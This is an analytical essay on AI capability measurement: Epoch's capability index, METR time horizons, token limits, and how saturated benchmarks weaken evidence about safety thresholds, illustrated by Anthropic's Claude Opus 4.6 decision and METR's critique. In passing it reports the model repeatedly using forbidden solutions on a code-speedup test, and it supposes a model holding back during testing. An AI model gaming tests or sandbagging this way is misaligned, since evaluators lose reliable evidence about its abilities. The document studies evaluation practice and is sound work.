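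### Uneven abilities

A single number works well only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is broadly true of language models, as the first component in Ruan and colleagues' study shows, but there are clear exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

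*Domain-specific ECI* describes the separate scores that Epoch AI now publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's ability from the benchmarks in that field. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted a separate statistical model. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

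Epoch AI's scores for individual fields can show that a model is unusually strong in one field, but not which field is progressing fastest, because each score is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If cybersecurity skills had improved twice as much as mathematical skills between those two models, both scores would still have risen by 20 points.

Another approach is to estimate several abilities at once. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), posted on LessWrong, divides ability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on the same scales. In the summer of 2026, AI models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. Estimating more abilities makes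 the results less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates when models would overtake people by a few months to several years.

### Benchmark training and faulty questions

Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of training towards any one of them, but it doesn't help if developers train towards most of them. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' estimated ability on nine recent benchmarks that large developers had used in their announcements and ten that those developers had not. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

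This is only weak evidence that the problem is small. A developer may train towards a benchmark without announcing its score, and general practice on programming problems would raise results in both groups. Epoch AI accepts that ECI may overestimate some models and sees signs that developers of open models train towards benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed ones. If so, open models are further behind the best closed models than their scores suggest. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

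Faulty questions cause a different error, because the formula assumes that a strong enough model can score 100%. Suppose wrong answer keys lower the ceiling of the easy benchmark in the example to 90%. Model C, with a true ability of 4, then scores 88% on it instead of 98%, which is the score a model with an ability of 2 would get if the benchmark had no faulty questions. Model C's score on the hard benchmark still corresponds to an ability of 4. If the analyst knows the difficulties and slopes, and both benchmarks have the same number of questions, the most likely ability given both scores is about 3.4.

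The error is large because a score of 88% on the easy benchmark doesn't look saturated. The formula gives it about as much weight as the equally high score on the hard benchmark, even though the easy benchmark can no longer separate strong models. Adding harder benchmarks reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

Rescaling the scores to the true ceiling before fitting the curve corrects this error, and Epoch AI did so for its WeirdML index. In the example, rescaling turns 88% back into 98%, and both benchmarks again give an ability of 4. But this method requires a separate ceiling estimate for every benchmark in the index, and nobody has audited most benchmarks the way FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro were audited.

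## Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR expresses its time horizon in hours of skilled human work, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. The horizon has no maximum, but METR can only estimate it from the tasks it has, and few of them are long enough that the best models fail them.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which has four steps:

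1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. A model attempts the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

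The curve has the formula

chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This is the item response formula from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

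The current set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

### Why the upper bound fails first

METR calculates a 95% interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. If many tasks are longer than a model's horizon, almost every sample contains enough failures to locate where the curve crosses 50%, but if only a few are, the crossing point depends on a handful of results.

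Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and that this figure is exact because there are many such tasks. The evaluators also have 20 eight-hour tasks and nothing longer. They draw a straight line in log-odds through the two success rates and extend it to 50%.

| Eight-hour tasks solved (of 20) | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 hours |
| 11 | 11 hours |
| 12 | 19 hours |
| 13 | 43 hours |
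| 14 | 210 hours |
| 16 | no limit |

A result of 12 out of 20 has a standard error of about two tasks, so chance could easily produce anything from 10 to 14. Two fewer successes would cut the horizon by a little more than half, while two more would multiply it by 11. With 16 successes, the line is flat and never reaches 50%.

METR's published intervals show the same lopsided growth. The first four rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from the website Tokenfeed.

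| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |

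The lower bound stays at roughly half the estimate throughout, because even the strongest models are tested on plenty of shorter tasks that a weaker model would fail. Only the upper bound moves further from the estimate. On an accuracy chart, saturation appears as a flat line, but here the estimates keep rising and saturation appears as growing uncertainty about how high the true values could be.

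Cotra, who works at METR, gives the counts behind the interval for Opus 4.6. Of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably, leaving only five it never solved. Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper bound, so the bound has become unstable. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

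The same thing happened on a separate set of tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the set, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's time horizon between eight minutes and one hour.

### How far the analysis can move the estimate

When long tasks are scarce, the choice of statistical method matters more. Aigazine reported that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached almost 98 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The correction changed the 50% horizons of earlier models much less.

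METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, then tried several other reasonable changes.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

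In the second row, the model's 50% horizon gets shorter even though its results improve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit badly, and the fitted curve is shallower. Since no task is longer than 30 hours, there is little data at the long end to correct this, and the curve crosses 50% too late. Removing the careless failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and almost doubles the 80% horizon.

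The published curve for Opus 4.6 is very shallow. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes the slope β about 0.6. On this curve, the model has a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one. METR would need a great many tasks in that range to determine the 50% horizon.

The drop on private tasks comes mostly from a few exercises in RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 solved three of them on every attempt, whereas Opus 4.5 had solved them on 50%, 25% and 0% of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimization problem. METR therefore regards the drop as an example of how much a handful of tasks can matter, not as evidence of cheating.

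Errors in task lengths are also large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose length was overestimated, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. METR adjusts for this only roughly, by adding more noise to the data, observing the effect and extrapolating backwards. All the figures in the table fall within the published interval, though the last is close to its edge.

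Faulty tasks would cause a different problem for measuring horizons at higher reliability. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) points out that if broken tasks kept models from ever scoring above 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Even with sound tasks, METR thinks it would need about 300 varied ones at each length.

### Adding longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR has done twice in 2026. In January it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31. The upper bound on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

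The new tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new set, which it assembled without rigid selection rules. Updating a benchmark can therefore make progress over the same period look faster.

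Making long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If two people each need 32 hours for a task, timing 50 such tasks takes 3,200 hours, and some of the attempts will fail. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are the same kind of thing as short ones. A year-long software project consists mostly of pieces that different people can do in parallel, whereas five people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by splitting them up, and its time horizon would no longer show the longest project it could handle. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because whoever divides up the project has to understand all of it.

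METR published its second renewal on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so the end points alone suggest a slightly slower pace than the fitted trend.

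The 27-hour figure can't simply be added to the older series. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview in March would have grown to about 75 by November. In early March, Cotra guessed that models would pass 100 hours on METR's kind of task by the end of the year. Either the old set exaggerated horizons at its upper end, as the adjustments for Opus 4.6 suggest, or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same length, or both. If the same models aren't tested on both sets, a chart that combines the results would show a slowdown that might not exist.

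Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimization, so human results on those tasks are no longer much use for measuring the strongest models. The remaining weaknesses are in work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but progress there depends on human judgement of each result, which is slow and varies between judges.

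This gap is a reason to be careful with time horizons measured on checkable tasks, which models practice most in reinforcement learning. For questions about actual research, METR has also used other evidence, as in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Whether human time measures difficulty

The time horizon assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, and that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

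log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve is the same for all models, and its slope can vary, but it never decreases. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

The curve relating human completion time to difficulty for models was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range differ in difficulty, but the time a person needs is a poor predictor of which ones will be hard for a model. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

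To see how this could distort a trend, suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of task length, except between two and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a unit in total. A model series that improves by one unit a year would cross that range in six months, then take four years to get from 30 minutes to eight hours. The chart would show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though the models improved at a constant rate.

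The real effect is smaller. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than a standard one on all twelve of their measures, but most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability without converting it to time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart. METR's trend may therefore track ability better than it tracks task length.

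They also warn that nobody knows what f looks like beyond the present tasks. If f has another flat stretch above 30 hours, horizons could jump there with little improvement in ability. If f is unusually steep there, horizons could stall while models continue to improve.

The time a task takes humans is a weaker predictor of model success in some other fields. In video understanding, METR found only a weak link between the two. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

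A second check concerns the human times themselves. METR uses the average of the successful attempts as if it were exact, and it ignores failed ones. In late November 2026 the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable:

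- Their intervals became 14% wider.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a person who gives up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A constant proportional error in task lengths does not change the doubling time. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. That is modest for a long-term forecast but serious for deciding whether a particular model can already do a given task.

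An error in estimated task length that grows with the length of the task would distort the doubling time. Suppose METR measures a rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, but the longest tasks take half as long as it estimated. The true rise is then three doublings, and the true doubling time is a third longer than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible cause of such an error, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. METR has a similar worry about the long tasks whose lengths it estimated without timing anyone, because a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

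### Token limits and false plateaus

A model can also fail a long task because the evaluators stopped it too early. Every attempt has a limit on tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes. Suppose a task needs a million tokens for each hour it would take a person, and the limit is 2.5 million. No model can then finish a task longer than two and a half hours. If 60 of 100 tasks are shorter than that, even a perfect model scores 60%.

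From the scores alone, a tight token limit looks the same as a noise ceiling of 60%. Its effect on a time horizon is more deceptive. The model fails the long tasks on every attempt, which produces a short horizon with a misleadingly narrow interval, whereas a shortage of long tasks at least produces a wide interval, which shows that the estimate is uncertain.

In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with different token limits in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. In its set of short cybersecurity exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from one million to 10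 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%.

Long tasks reach the token limit first. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many. The results varied a lot around this pattern, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

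Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best recent models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14. The power law implies that this 20-fold increase in tokens would have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only obstacle. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, so the models were also limited by their ability.

The token limit also affects the trend. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit understates their ability more than that of older models. In February 2026, AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens and estimated that cybersecurity horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. When it later compared limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

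METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. But longer tasks need more tokens. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. AISI therefore recommends reporting performance as a curve over a range of token limits. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

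Some plateaus remain even with a higher token limit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack, and little where it gets no such feedback.

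## What a saturated test can show about a safety threshold

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon between 5 and 66 hours. A forecaster can work with an estimate that loose, but a developer has to decide yes or no whether such a model needs stronger safeguards. Many large developers have written rules for that decision, known as frontier safety policies or frameworks. The first began as a pilot in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them.

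These rules set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds in early 2026 was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. No quick test measures that directly, so developers use easier tasks as proxies. Once the best models pass those tasks, the results are much weaker evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold.

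### From a threshold to a test score

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to get from a general worry to a test:

1. Decide which decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model.
2. Work out who might cause harm with the model, and in what circumstances.
3. Identify the abilities that would make the biggest difference to those people.
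4. Set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.
5. Test at that level and within a margin around it.

In their example, an official worries that software developers working at critical infrastructure could use AI to attack it. The AI is worth testing for skill at attacking networks, which most of these developers lack, but not for general programming ability, which they already have.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold before testing starts. It should be clear enough that the same experts would also agree, once they see the results, on whether a model has crossed it. A dispute after testing is much more damaging than one before, because a decision about a particular model then depends on how the dispute is resolved.

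*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure at Google DeepMind, which matches each threshold to a score on a set of tasks. A lower score then supports an inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Choosing the score takes judgement. For example, the mark of 0.6 on one of Anthropic's research tests came from its designer's opinion.

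Developers usually set the mark below the score they would expect at the threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons for this margin: testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, people may later find better ways to use it, and the developer may need months of warning to prepare. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

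Suppose a model at the real threshold would score 80% on a test. The log-odds of the best models' scores rise by two a year, and the developer tests every six months, so they rise by one between tests. If better tools could add another 0.5, the developer should set the alert 1.5 below the threshold in log-odds, which is a score of 47%. If progress doubles in speed, the alert has to drop to 25%.

A nearly saturated test can't measure such a margin reliably. If a model at the threshold would score 99.75%, the same 1.5 units put the alert at 98.9%. On 200 questions, that is the difference between about half a wrong answer and two, on average.

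The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires a safety margin. Developers who sign it must define measurable levels for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. When the only test for the highest level saturates, a developer can no longer use the score to show that the model is below that level. The developer then has to find other evidence, or treat the level as reached and define a higher one.

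### Rule-out tests and harder tests

A rule-out test is easier than the threshold. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's whole job should also be able to speed up a piece of code, so a model that can't speed up the code can't do the job. Passing the test doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold, because many models could speed up the code and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

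*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out two premises that the argument from failure depends on. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing is unlikely to cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see weaker forms of an ability before the dangerous form appears. A pass on a rule-out test can be an early sign of this kind, so it is a reason to investigate further, even though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

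*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this problem with examples from biology. Models did well on tests of knowledge, but sceptics could reply that practical work requires more than knowledge. Companies can then test whether a model solves practical problems, and after that whether it can teach a beginner, but a sceptic will have a reasonable objection each time. The essay warns that models could match experts on every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

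The essay proposes starting from a result that would justify those precautions and working backwards. Ideally, the test would be a randomized trial in which beginners attempt a complete but relatively harmless project, half with AI and half with only the internet. One reader pointed out why the comparison matters: high success rates in both groups would be worrying but would not show that AI was responsible. Such a trial would cost far more than a benchmark. The essay leaves open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50%.

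Some tests have one threshold for ruling out danger and a higher one that counts as evidence of it. On two long virology tests, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the need for its level 3 safeguards and scores above 80% as showing the need for them. Scores in between called for more evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 90% on the two tests, and Anthropic released it with level 3 safeguards.

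### What a pass is worth

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being above a threshold, and models above it pass a rule-out test 99% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are above the threshold, and 99 of those pass. If 10% of the 900 models below the threshold also pass, that adds another 90. A model that passes therefore has a 99 in 189 chance, or about 52%, of being above the threshold.

As models improve, more of those below the threshold pass too. When 90% of them do, there are 810 passes from models below the threshold and 99 from models above it. A pass then raises the chance that a model is above the threshold from 10% to only 11%. The table also includes a hard test that half of the models above the threshold and 1% of those below it pass.

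| Test | Models above threshold that pass | Models below threshold that pass | Chance of being above after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | 99% | 10% | 52% | 0.1% |
| Same test, saturated | 99% | 90% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Hard test | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |

Failing the saturated test would still be good evidence of safety, since the chance that the model is over the safety threshold falls from 10% to 1.1%. But only 9% of models fail it, compared with 81% before saturation, so the developer will usually see a pass, which is uninformative.

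When a result is uninformative, the conclusion depends almost entirely on what the developer believed beforehand. A pass on the saturated test raises a starting chance of 40% only to 42%. Ten passes on tests of the same kind would raise a 10% chance to 22% if the tests were independent, but the actual increase is probably smaller because the same general improvement in models likely explains most of the passes.

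The strength of a failure as evidence depends on the 99% figure, which assumes that testers almost always get a capable model to perform. Suppose they manage it only 70% of the time, because their tools are poor or the model holds back. A failure on the unsaturated rule-out test then leaves a 3.6% chance that the model is above the threshold, about 30 times the chance under the 99% assumption.

### How many failures are enough

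A model that fails a few times may still succeed occasionally. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided statistical test to address this problem. The evaluator chooses the highest acceptable success rate and checks whether the results show that the true rate is lower.

A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out that success rate, an evaluator needs enough consecutive failures to make this probability less than 5%. That takes 29 failures for a success rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Anthropic often uses 30 attempts, which can't rule out a success rate of 9% even if all of them fail. That rate would matter if an attacker could keep trying.

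Testing many abilities at once increases the chance of a false all-clear. With the simplest correction for ten abilities, ruling out a 1% success rate takes 528 failures per ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a procedure that stops testing once the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the number of attempts by up to 40% on average when the ability is absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several well-known negative results came from too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

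### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold based on an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this decision.

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 427 times |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4 times | 34 times |
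| Improving a weaker model's results on a text task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 22 |
| Second set of AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

The 427-fold speedup came from an experimental set of tools built around the model. With Anthropic's standard tools, the best result was a 190-fold speedup. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. Changing the tools therefore moved the result from the equivalent of just under eight hours of expert work to more than 40. A safety margin has to allow for differences of this size, because outsiders may build better tools than the developer did.

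For most of these tests, Anthropic reports the best of 30 attempts. This is sensible for a rule-out test, since one success shows that the model can do the task, but it also makes passing easier. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30. On the code task, the average result with the standard tools was also above 100 times, so the model didn't pass by luck alone. However, the model repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a code-speedup test. Anthropic believed such problems did not change its overall assessment.

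Opus 4.6 fell just short of passing a test for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified when passing required more than 22.5. If the test were used to rule out a capability level, this result would place the model below a level whose requirements Anthropic had already met. OpenAI found faults in many of the benchmark's hard tasks, so a noise ceiling may explain part of the shortfall.

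Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of the Cybench cybersecurity challenges on a single try, and all of them at least once in 30 tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 79%. The latest gain was smaller than the previous one in percentage points (14 versus 19) but larger in log-odds (1.3 versus 0.9), so the raw scores obscured a faster improvement. Anthropic described all its existing cybersecurity tests as saturated and concluded that it could no longer use them to track progress, although the model scored only 66% on one of them, CyberGym. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so these scores did not determine which safeguards the model needed.

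The automated biology tests were also mostly saturated, and Anthropic relied more on experts and on trials with people. In one trial, experts who had help from Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of 18. Anthropic would have considered the next threshold hard to rule out if the average had been below 1.8. It had used a cutoff of 4.5 in earlier rounds and lowered it after consulting experts. The Opus 4.6 result was above both cutoffs, but an average of three errors with a future model would fall below only the old one.

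### Sixteen answers

Without useful automated tests, Anthropic based its decision about AI research mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of work on tools, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it.

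Anthropic contacted all five respondents who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other replies had seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic reported that each respondent had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about it after reflection. It then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

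The staff also described weaknesses that the automated tests had not revealed. The model struggled to manage a week of loosely defined work, change a plan when new information came in, and keep track of a large body of code. Separately, Anthropic found that the model failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would find straightforward. These failures also help rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and in some ways they are better evidence than a benchmark because they come from the actual job.

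Anthropic called its judgment that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed the model in a "gray zone". It expected that models in the near future would probably cross the threshold. In its Risk Report the same month, Anthropic still rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. These judgments are compatible because the model might have been close to an entry-level researcher on well-defined tasks, but Anthropic thought it was far from being able to automate all the company's AI research.

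### METR's review

METR (2026) published a review of that part of the Risk Report in May. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied partly on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. This evidence appeared after the release, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion but could not have justified its decision in February.

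Most of METR's criticism concerned the survey questions, which it had seen. The lowest answer on the main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would still have been none out of 16. The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been selected at random, up to 17% of Anthropic's technical staff could have held the opposite view.

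The wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the main question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. Corrections could therefore lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it, even if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

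One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. METR called this a significant problem in its original review. It dropped the point from the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

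METR also had objections that better survey questions would not have answered. One was that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Another was that Anthropic assumed AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

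For future surveys, METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either adding a "below 1%" option or letting respondents choose any percentage. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders' estimates of that growth vary widely, but Anthropic knows how much compute its own models used, so it should be able to estimate the growth more accurately.

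METR's independence had limits. Anthropic supplied confidential material and could have vetoed publication of the review, although it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive details from a review but not block it.

### Ruling out or thinking unlikely

Other critics objected to the standard of proof. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought releasing the model was correct but that Anthropic's process was breaking down. He thinks a developer has to rule out that a model is above the threshold, not just find it unlikely. He would apply the stronger safeguards if staff saw even a 10% chance that the model qualifies. By that standard, the imaginary model with a 10% starting chance needs them before any testing. It would still need them after passing a saturated test, though failing a good rule-out test would remove the need.

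Zvi also quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause its AI development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the situation "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for Anthropic, because neither it nor its competitors faced any real pressure to do better.

Under the rules in force in February, crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic wrote this case anyway and published it a few days after the release. The rules would not have required a halt, so a wrong answer about the threshold would have changed little in practice. This argument is weaker at higher thresholds, where the safeguards cost more and a developer can't simply adopt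 them whenever it is unsure.

### Tripwires

Many of the remaining uses for saturated tests depend on what the developer does with the result. The most cautious use is to treat a pass as a tripwire, meaning that the developer must respond even though a pass doesn't prove the model is dangerous. Anthropic did roughly this when it wrote the extra risk report. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers who can't translate a threshold into a test score should at least choose a lower score that triggers a new assessment.

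Suppose precautions would completely prevent the harm from a model above the threshold. If there is a 10% chance that the model is above it, the precautions are worthwhile when the harm would be at least ten times as large as the burden they impose. A pass on the saturated test lowers that ratio only to about nine, while a pass on the unsaturated test lowers it to about two. The saturated result therefore hardly affects the decision, though the original 10% chance may already have justified the precautions.

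The tripwire also works only once. On the saturated test in the example, 909 of 1,000 models would set off the alarm, and 810 of those alarms would be false. Gekker and colleagues warn that people can lose trust in tests that lead to unnecessary restrictions and then give a real warning less attention. After the first alarm, the developer needs to either keep the precautions in place or find a better test.

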